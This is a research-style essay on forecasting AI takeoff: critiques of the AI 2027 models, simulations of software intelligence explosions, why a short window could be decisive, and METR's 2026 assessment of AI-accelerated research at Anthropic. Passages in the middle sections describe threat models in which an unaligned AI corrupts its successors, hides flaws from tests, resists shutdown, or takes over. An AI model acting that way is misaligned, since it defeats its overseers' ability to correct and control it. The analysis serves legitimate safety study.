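The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, has separate models for its timeline and its takeoff. The timeline models forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning AI equivalent to making all of a company's coders as good as its best one, 30 times faster and 30 times as numerous. One model extended METR's time-horizon trend. The other estimated when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, then added time for the gaps between those tasks and real work.

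The takeoff model estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next, then divided that time by how much AI would speed up the research. If people needed four years and AI made research five times as fast throughout, the step would take under ten months. The model assumed a fixed supply of computing power and set r, the returns to research, at 2.77 at one point and 1.56 at another, which correspond to values of b between 0.64 and 0.78. The AI Futures Project later said it had estimated r crudely, by working backwards from its guess about how long the first step would take people.

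The new model predicts a slower takeoff mostly because the forecasters now expect AI's research taste to improve less quickly. They based the new rate on how fast AI had passed through the human range on other measures. In chess, for example, decades passed between the first program to beat a novice and the first to beat the world champion. Research taste may not follow the same pattern, but the new rate is at least based on data about AI, while the old one was based on an intuition about people.

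### Five extra years

The older time-horizon model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, with every input at its median and the horizon growing faster than exponentially. The December model predicted one in December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke down the difference as follows.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of inputs, mostly about how the time horizon grows | 1 year |
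| Diminishing returns to research, and less help from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in the company's computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute included as an input to research | 1 year |

The largest item combines two corrections. In the old model, the forecasters had assumed without noticing that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast. Under Jones's law, the extra growth fades as ideas get harder to find.

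The old model also overestimated how much AI would speed up research before it could replace coders. In that model, an AI halfway to a superhuman coder, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, already provided half of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale. If a superhuman coder makes research five times as fast, an AI at the halfway point would make it about 2.2 times as fast. The new model's early speed-ups are much smaller. About half of this difference came from the old model's optimistic method, and the other half from a bug in the code that filled in the speed-ups between the present and the superhuman coder.

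A physicist who writes as titotal pointed out the bug in a June 2025 critique. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that fixing it delayed the median by about nine months. This fix, other corrections from titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, and some small ones of the project's own together moved the time-horizon model's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

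Very little of the five-year change came from new observations about AI. The clearest example is slower growth than expected in the 80% time horizon, which accounts for 0.6 years of the first item. The project said that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had. The forecasts' earlier dates had depended on an unnoticed assumption and a programming error, neither of which could have been found by measuring AI.

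Press coverage made the change look larger still, because several newspapers compared 2027, which the authors had considered the most likely year, with the new model's output at median inputs. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) compares each forecaster's own medians over time. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035.

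The forecast dates soon moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues again expected full automation of AI research in 2027.

### A simulation that starts after automation

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden ask a narrower question in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They assume that AI has already automated research, hold computing power fixed, and simulate how much progress better software alone can bring. At the start, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher. Each system is as capable as that researcher and thinks 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much research labour.

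Three inputs drive the results:

- The initial speed-up is how much faster software progress becomes on the day this AI starts work. It ranges from 2 to 32 times the pace of 2020–24, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research, r, range from 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. Davidson and Houlden reduce their estimates to allow for limited experiment compute.
- The distance to the ceiling is how much more efficient software can become before it reaches fundamental limits. It ranges from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

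Each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last, where p measures how well researchers can work in parallel. The value of r falls by a fixed amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. Progress accelerates until r drops below 1, then slows. That turning point comes a sixth of the way to the ceiling if r starts at 1.2, and almost three quarters of the way if it starts at 3.6.

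The results compare the simulated pace with recent AI progress from software and computing power combined.

| Amount of progress at the recent pace | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

About three years of AI progress separate GPT-2 from the first version of ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden think that fitting thirty years of progress into one year would require either 30 orders of magnitude of further efficiency gains or a radically new kind of AI.

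The one-year figures follow almost directly from the assumed initial speed-up. Software has supplied about half of recent progress, so with computing power fixed, software must average six times its recent pace to produce three years of overall progress in one year, and twenty times to produce ten. The initial speed-up is drawn from a log-uniform range, meaning that each doubling within the range is equally likely. A draw exceeds 6 about 60% of the time and 20 about 17% of the time. The simulation's unrounded results are close to these, at 57% and 18%, because the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down roughly offset each other over a full year.

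Acceleration matters more over shorter periods. To fit three years of progress into four months, software progress must average 18 times its recent pace. The initial speed-up exceeds 18 in only about 21% of draws, but the simulated probability of making three years of progress in four months is about 40%.

The initial speed-up should therefore get more scrutiny than it usually does in debates about r. One of the main sources for its estimate is a survey of five AI researchers, who guessed that such a system would speed up overall progress by between 2 and 20 times. When they were asked about each source of speed-up separately, their average guess rose from 5 times to 14. Davidson and Houlden call the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers. They estimate a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median in AI 2027's takeoff model.

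### Eight parameters instead of 33

Thomas Kwa's model for METR tests whether the AI Futures Model's dates depend on its complexity. It drops research taste and time horizons, and keeps a version of Jones's law:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, L is human labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ (zeta) give the returns to labour and computing power. As f rises, S grows faster, which raises f further.

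Kwa meant the forecast to be cautious, so the model keeps people as a permanent bottleneck, leaves out faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons, and assumes slower growth in computing power after 2029. The median date for 99% automation is still 2032. By 2035, research output in most runs is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level.

The two models give similar dates, which shows that the early 2030s do not depend on superhuman taste or an exploding time horizon. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the dates are right, because Kwa started from the AI Futures Model and took his input ranges from other timeline models and from asking around. He also set the ρ of the compute objection at 0 instead of about −0.15, which lets labour and compute replace each other more easily and tends to make the dates earlier.

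Kwa's model provides little information about the length of the window. It leaves out research taste, so it can't represent the stage in which better judgement makes each experiment more valuable. Kwa notes that takeoff could be faster than the model predicts if that effect is large.

### Forerunners

Both approaches descend from Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model, also known as the Full Takeoff Model. It uses comparisons with the human brain to estimate the training compute needed for an AI that can do all cognitive tasks, and assumes that an AI that can do 20% of them needs less. Takeoff is the time it takes to get from the 20% level to the 100% level, during which partial automation speeds up research on software and chips. *Takeoff speeds report* counts a task as one that AI can do only if companies could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year.

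*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median date of 2045 for an AI that can do everything and a median takeoff of 3.6 years, assuming such an AI arrives before 2100. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected. The AI Futures Project reports that updating those inputs moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

A fast takeoff tends to come later in Davidson's model but earlier in the AI Futures Model. In Davidson's model, if the requirement for full automation stays the same, a narrow gap between automating 20% of tasks and automating all of them means AI reaches 20% late and has little time to speed up the remaining research. The AI Futures Model varies how effective automation is, which affects both the date and the speed of takeoff. So whether an early start makes a short takeoff more likely depends on which unknown a forecaster varies.

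Epoch AI built on the same approach with GATE, a model that also simulates the economy around AI development. GATE extends the core model with factors such as investors' uncertainty and how easily workers move between tasks. With median inputs, it predicts full automation in 2034. Neither GATE nor the Full Takeoff Model is designed to describe the period after full automation well.

### Measured and guessed inputs

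The AI Futures Project says that only some of its inputs rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The table shows where the main inputs come from.

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Current time horizon and its growth | METR's tests |
| Current coding uplift | Staff surveys, one METR study and private estimates, which disagree widely |
| Future growth in computing power and staff | Recent trends, with a judgement about when they will slow |
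| Time horizon of an Automated Coder | Judgement; Lifland's estimate was about 130 years |
| Speed-up from unlimited coding labour | Judgement; Lifland's 90% range was from 2 to about 200 times |
| How much better the best researchers' taste is | Judgement, with a small survey as a check |
| How fast AI's research taste improves | AI's past progress through the human range on other measures, and since August 2026 early results on research taste |

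Most of the measured inputs describe the present and help to date the start of the window. The window's length depends mainly on the guessed inputs, above all on how fast AI's taste in choosing experiments improves. It is also unclear what better taste means far above the human range. The model assumes that an AI three times as far above the median researcher as the best researcher will choose experiments about 50 times as valuable as the median researcher's, but nobody has observed a researcher that good.

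Forecasters who use the same model still disagree about how fast AI's research taste improves. In August 2026, Lifland's median for this rate was 2.3, Halstead's was 2.69 and Kokotajlo's was 3. Lifland had just raised his from 2.1 because of a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. Experiments on research taste could therefore narrow forecasts of takeoff speed more than further measurements of time horizons would.

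### The charge of false precision

Titotal's main complaint was that the AI 2027 models looked like rigorous research but were mostly guesswork. Titotal argued that people should not base life decisions on a model unless it has "strong conceptual justifications or empirical validation", and that the AI 2027 models had neither.

The faster-than-exponential curve in the time-horizon model started from a horizon of 15 minutes. The first doubling took 4.5 months, and each later one took 10% less time than the one before. Such a curve reaches infinity after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months whatever horizon it starts from. With Lifland's threshold of ten work-years, the superhuman coder arrives after about 37 months. Starting from a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would delay that arrival by only eight months. This version of the forecast therefore depended mostly on the assumed 10%, to which the original model attached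 no uncertainty, and hardly at all on the measured horizon that seemed to tie it to data.

The RE-Bench model had a similar weakness. Its write-up included a curve fitted to AI's past scores, but the simulation used the forecasters' own estimates of when AI would reach the required score. Lifland said the curve had informed those estimates, though they differed from it considerably.

The AI Futures Project accepted several of these points. It agreed that many different curves fit the time-horizon data and that it had argued poorly for its own choice. But it stood by the faster-than-exponential curve and said the curve should have had more than its original 45% weight. It argued, among other things, that a 2,000-year task requires much the same skills as a 1,000-year task, so AI that can do the shorter one is already close to doing the longer one.

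The project also defended its work more broadly, arguing that everyone who plans ahead has to make some assumption about AI. A person deciding whether to go to law school, for example, relies on a forecast even if they refuse to put a number on it. The project concluded that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". It compared its work to war games, which help armies prepare even though nobody expects them to predict a war exactly.

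This episode is a good defence of building and publishing such models. Because the project had released its code and offered to pay for corrections, titotal and Johnson could find mistakes that shifted the forecast by more than two years, which they could not have done with a forecast based on intuition. But it also supports titotal's warning about relying on the output, since the published median was wrong by the project's own later standards and nothing in its presentation showed this.

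The demand for empirical validation is harder to meet. Kwa wanted to test his model on years before 2026 but thought this was probably not feasible, because automation is the main effect he models and AI had automated very little research before 2025. Forecasters can check the parts of a simulation that cover the period before takeoff, such as coding uplift, but they can't check the predicted length of takeoff because they have no past takeoff to compare it with.

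The models also had less influence on the original scenario than many readers assumed. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says that the timeline and takeoff forecasts came fairly late in the project and mainly explained the authors' reasoning. The takeoff forecast helped space out the milestones, but moving the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting.

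Forecasters also use judgement to adjust the results after the simulation has finished. In August 2026 Halstead capped the length of each simulated takeoff at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability, to allow for faster chip production. In a quarter of cases he also imposed a minimum of six months, in case research has delays that the model omits. In January 2026 Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was about 1.5 years later than his model's, and his median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI was 1.5 years earlier. These adjustments shortened the gap between the two medians by about three years.

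## Why would a short window be decisive?

The simulation models estimate when takeoff starts and how long it lasts, but not whether people could reverse the result. How fast a change happens does not determine whether it is permanent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, briefly caught up with the best closed models in 2024 and then fell behind again in 2025. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that Russia took more than three centuries to increase its territory fifty-fold, and that the modern state still owes much of its power to that land. The forum post *AI is not normal technology* argues that AI could likewise transform society slowly and still be unlike any earlier technology.

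Forecasters who expect a short window to be decisive therefore need a reason besides its speed. They mainly give four:

- A small lead becomes a large gap in capability, which the leader uses to dominate everyone else.
- Governments and other institutions cannot respond in time.
- Flaws in one generation of AI pass to the next.
- Some choices are available only early on.

### How a lead of months grows

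Suppose a rival is three months behind the leading company when the leader automates its research and starts to progress ten times as fast. The rival needs another three months to reach the same point, and in that time the leader makes 30 months of ordinary progress. If the rival then speeds up just as much, it stays three months behind on the calendar and 30 months behind in capability. For comparison, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 30 months after the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

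The gap depends heavily on what the rival does. In the table, the leader starts three months ahead and moves at ten times the old pace throughout.

| What the rival does | Gap after 3 months, in months of ordinary progress | Gap after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the old pace | 30 | 111 |
| Moves at five times the old pace from the start | 18 | 63 |
| Moves at ten times the old pace from month 3 | 30 | 30 |
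| Moves at ten times the old pace from the start | 3 | 3 |
| Copies every advance one month late | 10 | 10 |
| Stays at the old pace, steals the leader's model in month 6, then moves at five times the old pace | 30 | 30 |

The theft in the last row immediately closes a gap of 57 months. But if the rival has fewer chips and progresses at only half the leader's pace, more than half of that gap has reopened six months later. To stay close, the rival would have to keep stealing or get more computing power.

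At the twofold acceleration of overall capability progress (as distinct from labour uplift) that METR found at Anthropic, a three-month lead equals only six months of ordinary progress. If progress keeps accelerating, the same three-month lead becomes a larger and larger capability gap. In the worked example of the growth equation, with an r of 1.39, the leader's software after three months is 1.7 times as good as that of a rival three months behind. By the time the leader's software has improved a thousandfold, it is about 28 times as good as the rival's. Ord expects this widening gap to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

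Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a leader could get far enough ahead for its lead to be decisive. A rival can steal the leader's model or train its own on that model's answers, a technique called distillation. They place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, while stopping a determined state requires level five. A state that expects to lose could also sabotage the leader's data centres or attack them with missiles.

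Sources disagree about how much rivals depend on copying. US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes analysts who offered other explanations for the narrowing gap, including greater efficiency. This matters because a leader could stop distillation (training on another model's outputs) by keeping its best model for internal use. Rivals that had relied on distillation would then fall behind just as the leader sped up, but rivals with good methods of their own would not.

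Leading companies seem to think their methods are worth hiding. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about the company's acceleration, and said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

### Whether a capability gap brings control

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a technological or other advantage large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months could provide one, because a few months might separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists ways a leader might turn better AI into military power. It could invent new weapons of mass destruction, use cyberattacks to disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, or automate its industry and build thousands of interceptors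 for each incoming missile.

Most of these plans require more than intelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that nuclear powers could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that military strength may still depend on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and that robotics has advanced comparatively slowly. They also doubt that any level of AI capability would be decisive by itself, since an AI at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29.

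A short window weakens this last objection most, since fast progress would put 15 levels between companies a few months apart. The objections about countermeasures and production are stronger. If a leader needed three years to build the weapons its AI had designed, a one-year takeoff would end before the weapons existed. Rivals could use that time to respond, although the leader could also use it to extend its lead.

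Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a leader can hold a decisive advantage only if it controls its own AI, and that fast, careless development makes such control less likely. This is a good argument against racing, but a short window could still be decisive, because an AI takeover would settle the outcome with no human winner.

The advantage also does not have to be real to have permanent effects. Rendall and colleagues warn that states might go to war because they fear that the balance of power is about to shift. AI makes that balance easier to misjudge, because governments cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles, and two governments may reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead.

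### Slow institutions

Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments of AI will be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s. If progress were ten times faster than before, a decade's worth at the old pace would happen between one annual assessment and the next. Treaties and new institutions often take years to negotiate, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that superintelligence would necessarily speed this up much. Political leaders usually serve for years, so those in office when a one-year window opened would probably make the decisions until it closed.

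Ord worries that AI would speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. Capabilities would advance faster than safety research, deliberation inside the company and public understanding. Institutions could use AI to catch up, but MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that British and American officials working on sensitive matters could not easily use the best models.

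Preparation can shorten these delays. A government that had already passed the necessary laws and agreed on what would trigger them could act within days. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend choosing such a trigger beforehand, because if each advance looks modest, people may never agree that something serious is happening. The length of the window therefore matters less than how it compares with the time institutions need to act.

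### Flaws that pass between generations

If AI does the research, each generation of AI helps build, train and test the next. Ord points out that a single unaligned AI (one with goals its developers did not intend) could deliberately corrupt all its successors. An accidental flaw might also spread if the AI that checked the new model had the same blind spot.

People could still undo the damage if they found the flaw and had kept an earlier, sound model to restart from. A short generation time makes this harder. If a thorough inspection takes two months and a new generation arrives every six months, people can finish inspecting one generation before it produces the next. If a new generation arrives every month, two more will exist by the time the inspection ends, and the company will have to discard all of them if it finds a problem. Going back also means losing more progress when the pace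 is faster. If progress is ten times faster than before, returning to a three-month-old model means giving up 30 months of progress at the old pace, which a company with close rivals would be reluctant to do.

This argument depends on an AI whose flaws survive retraining and escape every test, and speed alone does not produce such an AI. The argument doesn't depend on a lead over rivals or a change in the wider economy, because the damage can happen entirely inside one company.

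### Choices that close early

Some opportunities would disappear before superintelligence could help anyone use them. MacAskill and Moorhouse's clearest example is an agreement between the United States and China to share power, whichever of them develops superintelligence first. Before they know who will win, each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. Once one side has won, it has no reason to share. The argument works only if the agreement would still bind the winner, and a country with a decisive advantage could probably break it.

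The same reasoning applies within a country. Almost everyone may now agree that no small group should be able to seize the government, but people will resist restrictions once they learn that they stand to gain power from AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could more easily help willing people who already have power than take over by itself, so a human power grab could come before an AI takeover becomes possible. The group that seized power would then control superintelligence when it arrived.

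Early rules can also last. The last significant international agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected governments to make major new agreements by around 2027. Those agreements could matter greatly if AI makes industry in space practical, since Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. The first country to use the rest could become far richer than all others without fighting anyone.

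Several of these choices could become unavailable before AI drives most AI research, so people who wait for clear evidence that a short, decisive window has opened may already have missed them. The choices could also disappear during a twenty-year takeoff, so they are a reason to prepare early however long takeoff lasts.

### The view that AI is a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades, as electricity and computers did, rather than in a sudden takeoff. *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes three stages: the invention of new methods, such as language models; the development of useful products, such as AI code editors; and diffusion, in which people adopt the products and then adapt their work to them. A high score on a capability test shows progress in the first stage but does not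 establish that anyone has a useful product.

On this view, a company's AI could improve enormously within a year and still change little outside the company for a long time. Firms would first have to reorganise, and engineers would have to build factories and run physical trials. Governments would see the effects arrive gradually and could correct their mistakes. The essay *Lab vs. Life* also raises the possibility that developers cannot build general AI in an "ivory tower" at all. If AI has to learn from use in the real world, slow adoption would delay the feedback loop as well as its effects.

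MacAskill and Moorhouse think physical work slows research only moderately. In their model, research input is 70% thinking and 30% physical labour and equipment. If the physical part doesn't grow, the thinking part has to grow 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as fast to sustain the same rate of progress. They expect AI's research capacity to grow far more than this requires, so they still think a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not, though they say a fixed lag of a few years could come first. Their calculation is about a decade of progress across many fields, so it is weak evidence that anything physical would be settled within one year.

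The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and become capable enough to make present estimates of its limits irrelevant. This reply assumes the fast takeoff that Narayanan and Kapoor dispute. They, in turn, write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that because they reject fast takeoff, they see no need to imagine a world further ahead. As a result, neither side has said much about a fast takeoff with slow diffusion, although Sarma and colleagues treat takeoff speed and diffusion speed as separate questions.

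Slow diffusion would block some paths to a decisive outcome and leave others open. A leader that needs new factories to win a war would have to wait for them. But a cyberattack requires only access to a network, a coup requires control of a few institutions, and a corrupted AI can pass on its flaws without any customer using it. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that a short window would close before AI transformed the whole economy, but the window could still be decisive.

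### What observers can measure now

The gap between leading developers is small. According to the Stanford report, when people compared answers from different models in March 2026, the top four companies scored within 22 points of one another on a scale like chess ratings. At that distance, people would prefer the first company's answers to the fourth's about 53% of the time. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, the best public models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within about four points of one another on its capabilities index. That gap is three or four months of progress at 15 points a year, and it is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

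Followers are further behind:

- Open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. The average difference of eight points was about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so the lag in months depends on how one measures it.
- In cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. The UK government's AI institute had found four to seven months, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).
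- Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range from 4 to 14, in another comparison by Epoch AI.

These figures are good evidence that no company has a decisive lead in public models today, but we can infer little from them about a takeoff. If the leader and its followers all moved at ten times the old pace, a seven-month lag would equal almost six years of ordinary progress. The trend in the lag is more informative. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind as the United States restricts chip exports and cracks down on distillation. A growing lag would suggest that followers need the leaders' chips and models to keep up, though it would not show which they need more.

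The most important gap is between the models companies use internally, which outsiders mostly cannot see. Release dates give only a rough idea of how long companies keep a model to themselves. Epoch AI's data list OpenAI's o3 as published in December 2024, but the version Epoch tested came out almost four months later. For most models the two dates are the same or days apart, but neither records when staff began to use the model. If progress were ten times faster, a four-month delay would hide more than three years of progress at the old pace. Companies could report when internal use of each model began without revealing how they built it.

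### Why nobody can test irreversibility in advance

Mowshowitz considers it realistic, though unlikely, that humanity will pass the point of no return during 2027. He lists this point separately from a visible AI takeover, which suggests that people might pass it without noticing. They may disagree about when it happened, because they are likely to gradually lose the ability to change the outcome. For example, a rival may lose the chance to catch up months before a government loses the ability to shut down data centres.

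Whether an outcome is irreversible depends on what would happen if people seriously tried to reverse it. If nobody tries, observers cannot tell whether people are unable to change it or just unwilling. Even a failed attempt doesn't prove that the outcome is irreversible, because a better attempt might have worked.

Companies and governments can rehearse parts of the problem, such as shutting down a model, restoring an older one or halting work at a data centre. A failed rehearsal would be a clear warning, but a successful one would be much less informative, because today's models are weaker than those that would exist near the end of a takeoff and may not resist in the same way. A realistic test would need an AI or a government already powerful enough to prevent people from reversing the outcome, so they could not undo a failed test.

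## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

A company's unreleased models matter most to the feedback loop, because its own researchers can use them before anyone else does. In autumn 2026, METR studied how such models were changing research at Anthropic. It concluded, in an assessment published on 5 November, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main cause. This is the best evidence so far that the loop has begun to have a substantial effect, but it covers a single company, and outsiders can check only part of it.

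### What METR had access to

The work ran for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed data on staff numbers, AI use, training compute and the benchmark scores of internal models. They also saw measurements from the first stage of training and from reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model, according to a list that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

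One useful piece of data was the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, which shows better than a release date when the model could start helping to build its successors. This date also exists for models that Anthropic never released. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, so it had to rely on scores that Anthropic had measured.

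Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR alone decided what to conclude. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text, but METR could say when Anthropic had done so and whether a conclusion depended on the missing material.

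### The measured acceleration

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, so a year at the new pace adds nearly as much to the score as two years at the old one.

| Analysis | Acceleration | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 | 1.5–2.8 (95% interval) |
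| Alternative ways of analysing the same index | None preferred | 1.1–2.9 |
| Index calculated with models from all developers | 1.4 | None given |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2 | 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |

The 95% interval is too narrow because it allows for errors in each model's score, but not for the choice of models or the way the index turns benchmark results into points. That conversion matters because capability has no natural unit. When a model goes from solving 80% of a benchmark to solving 90%, the size of the improvement depends on how much harder the extra tasks are. Recent gains look large if an index places the hard tasks far apart and small if it places them close together. METR tried several assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, and most fitted the data about equally well. The benchmark scores alone are therefore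 compatible with both almost no acceleration and nearly a tripling.

The figure of 1.4 is harder to interpret. METR suggests that the Anthropic-only analysis may have understated the company's earlier scores, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is not real and 1.4 is closer to the truth. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would distort the comparison and make 1.9 the better estimate.

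METR's overall judgement is nearer to 1.9 because the team also had evidence other than benchmarks, most of which Anthropic withheld from publication. Most of the team agreed on a rate of about 2. The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result.

Studying a single company avoids mistaking a shift in market share for faster growth at individual companies. Todd shows in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. But OpenAI had kept growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. The total accelerated because Anthropic, the faster-growing company, made up more of it.

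### A lasting change or a single jump

METR's figure also depends on where the old period ends and the new one begins. The old period runs from March 2024 to October 2025, and Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. If Anthropic's long-run pace were 12 points a year but its pace in the old period were only 10, a new pace of 19 would be 1.9 times the old period's pace but only about 1.6 times the long-run pace.

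This affects whether Anthropic has met a threshold it set for itself. Its safety policy of July 2026 puts the threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. But METR compared the present with an average pace, which makes a doubling easier to reach than a comparison with the fastest sustained pace would.

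A single jump could also look like a faster pace. If Anthropic's score had jumped 9 points in the spring of 2026 and otherwise kept rising by 10 points a year, it would have risen 19 points over the year but would rise only 10 the following year. Claude Mythos Preview was an obvious candidate for such a jump, since it scored well above Anthropic's earlier trend and was reportedly a larger kind of model than its predecessors.

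The scores of later models can help distinguish a single jump from a lasting change in pace, because after a single jump they should rise at the old rate. Mowshowitz concedes that, with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the underlying pace had not changed. He thinks the internal models rule this out. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published with one of its Haiku models, to about 1.9. METR likewise found that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible. This is reasonable evidence against a single jump, but it comes from about a year of data and a small number of models.

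### Causes other than AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI would add the other 0.8. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025, and Anthropic's staff disagree about how much of the change came from AI.

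METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. But extra chips for experiments, or extra people to run them, could raise the pace without any contribution from AI, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

However, hiring is unlikely to explain most of the acceleration. If software accounted for half of the earlier growth, then by Cotra's reasoning doubling the overall pace would require nine times as much labour as the old trend would have supplied, and even a 1.4-fold acceleration would require more than three times as much. The old trend already included fast hiring, so Anthropic would have had to hire on an extraordinary scale, or hire people far more productive than its existing staff.

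Reinforcement learning is a better candidate for explaining the acceleration. *METR Time Horizons* argued early in 2026 that companies had gained a temporary boost by expanding this kind of training from a small base. Such a boost could last a year or more, so it would look permanent until the expansion ended. A check on total training compute could also miss it if a company moved chips from the first stage of training to reinforcement learning and got more capability from each chip. METR had the data to test this because it saw the compute used for each kind of training separately. But Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, so readers cannot tell how well the evidence rules out reinforcement learning as the explanation.

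Tuning models to benchmarks would raise their scores without a matching rise in ability. AI might make this easier by helping staff write many practice problems that resemble the tests. If METR is right that Anthropic may tune its models less than its competitors do, the problem is smaller there than elsewhere. But tuning would still exaggerate the acceleration if Anthropic did more of it after October 2025 than before. METR's data on training would help detect such a change, since they don't depend on how a finished model does on a test.

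Judging by the interviews, AI could plausibly have caused the change by making ideas faster to implement. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. AI is still mostly helping people with their research. Staff described early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training, but nothing they said suggests that AI already drives most of the research, which is the point where the short decisive window would begin.

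### What an outsider can check

Readers can see METR's analysis of the index, its alternative assumptions, its conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. They can partly repeat the analysis using released models' scores. They cannot see the main grounds for the 80% figure, the analysis of what might hold research back, or most of the evidence METR found most informative. Some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic removed.

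The redacted evidence would not necessarily have settled the matter. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. METR also acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

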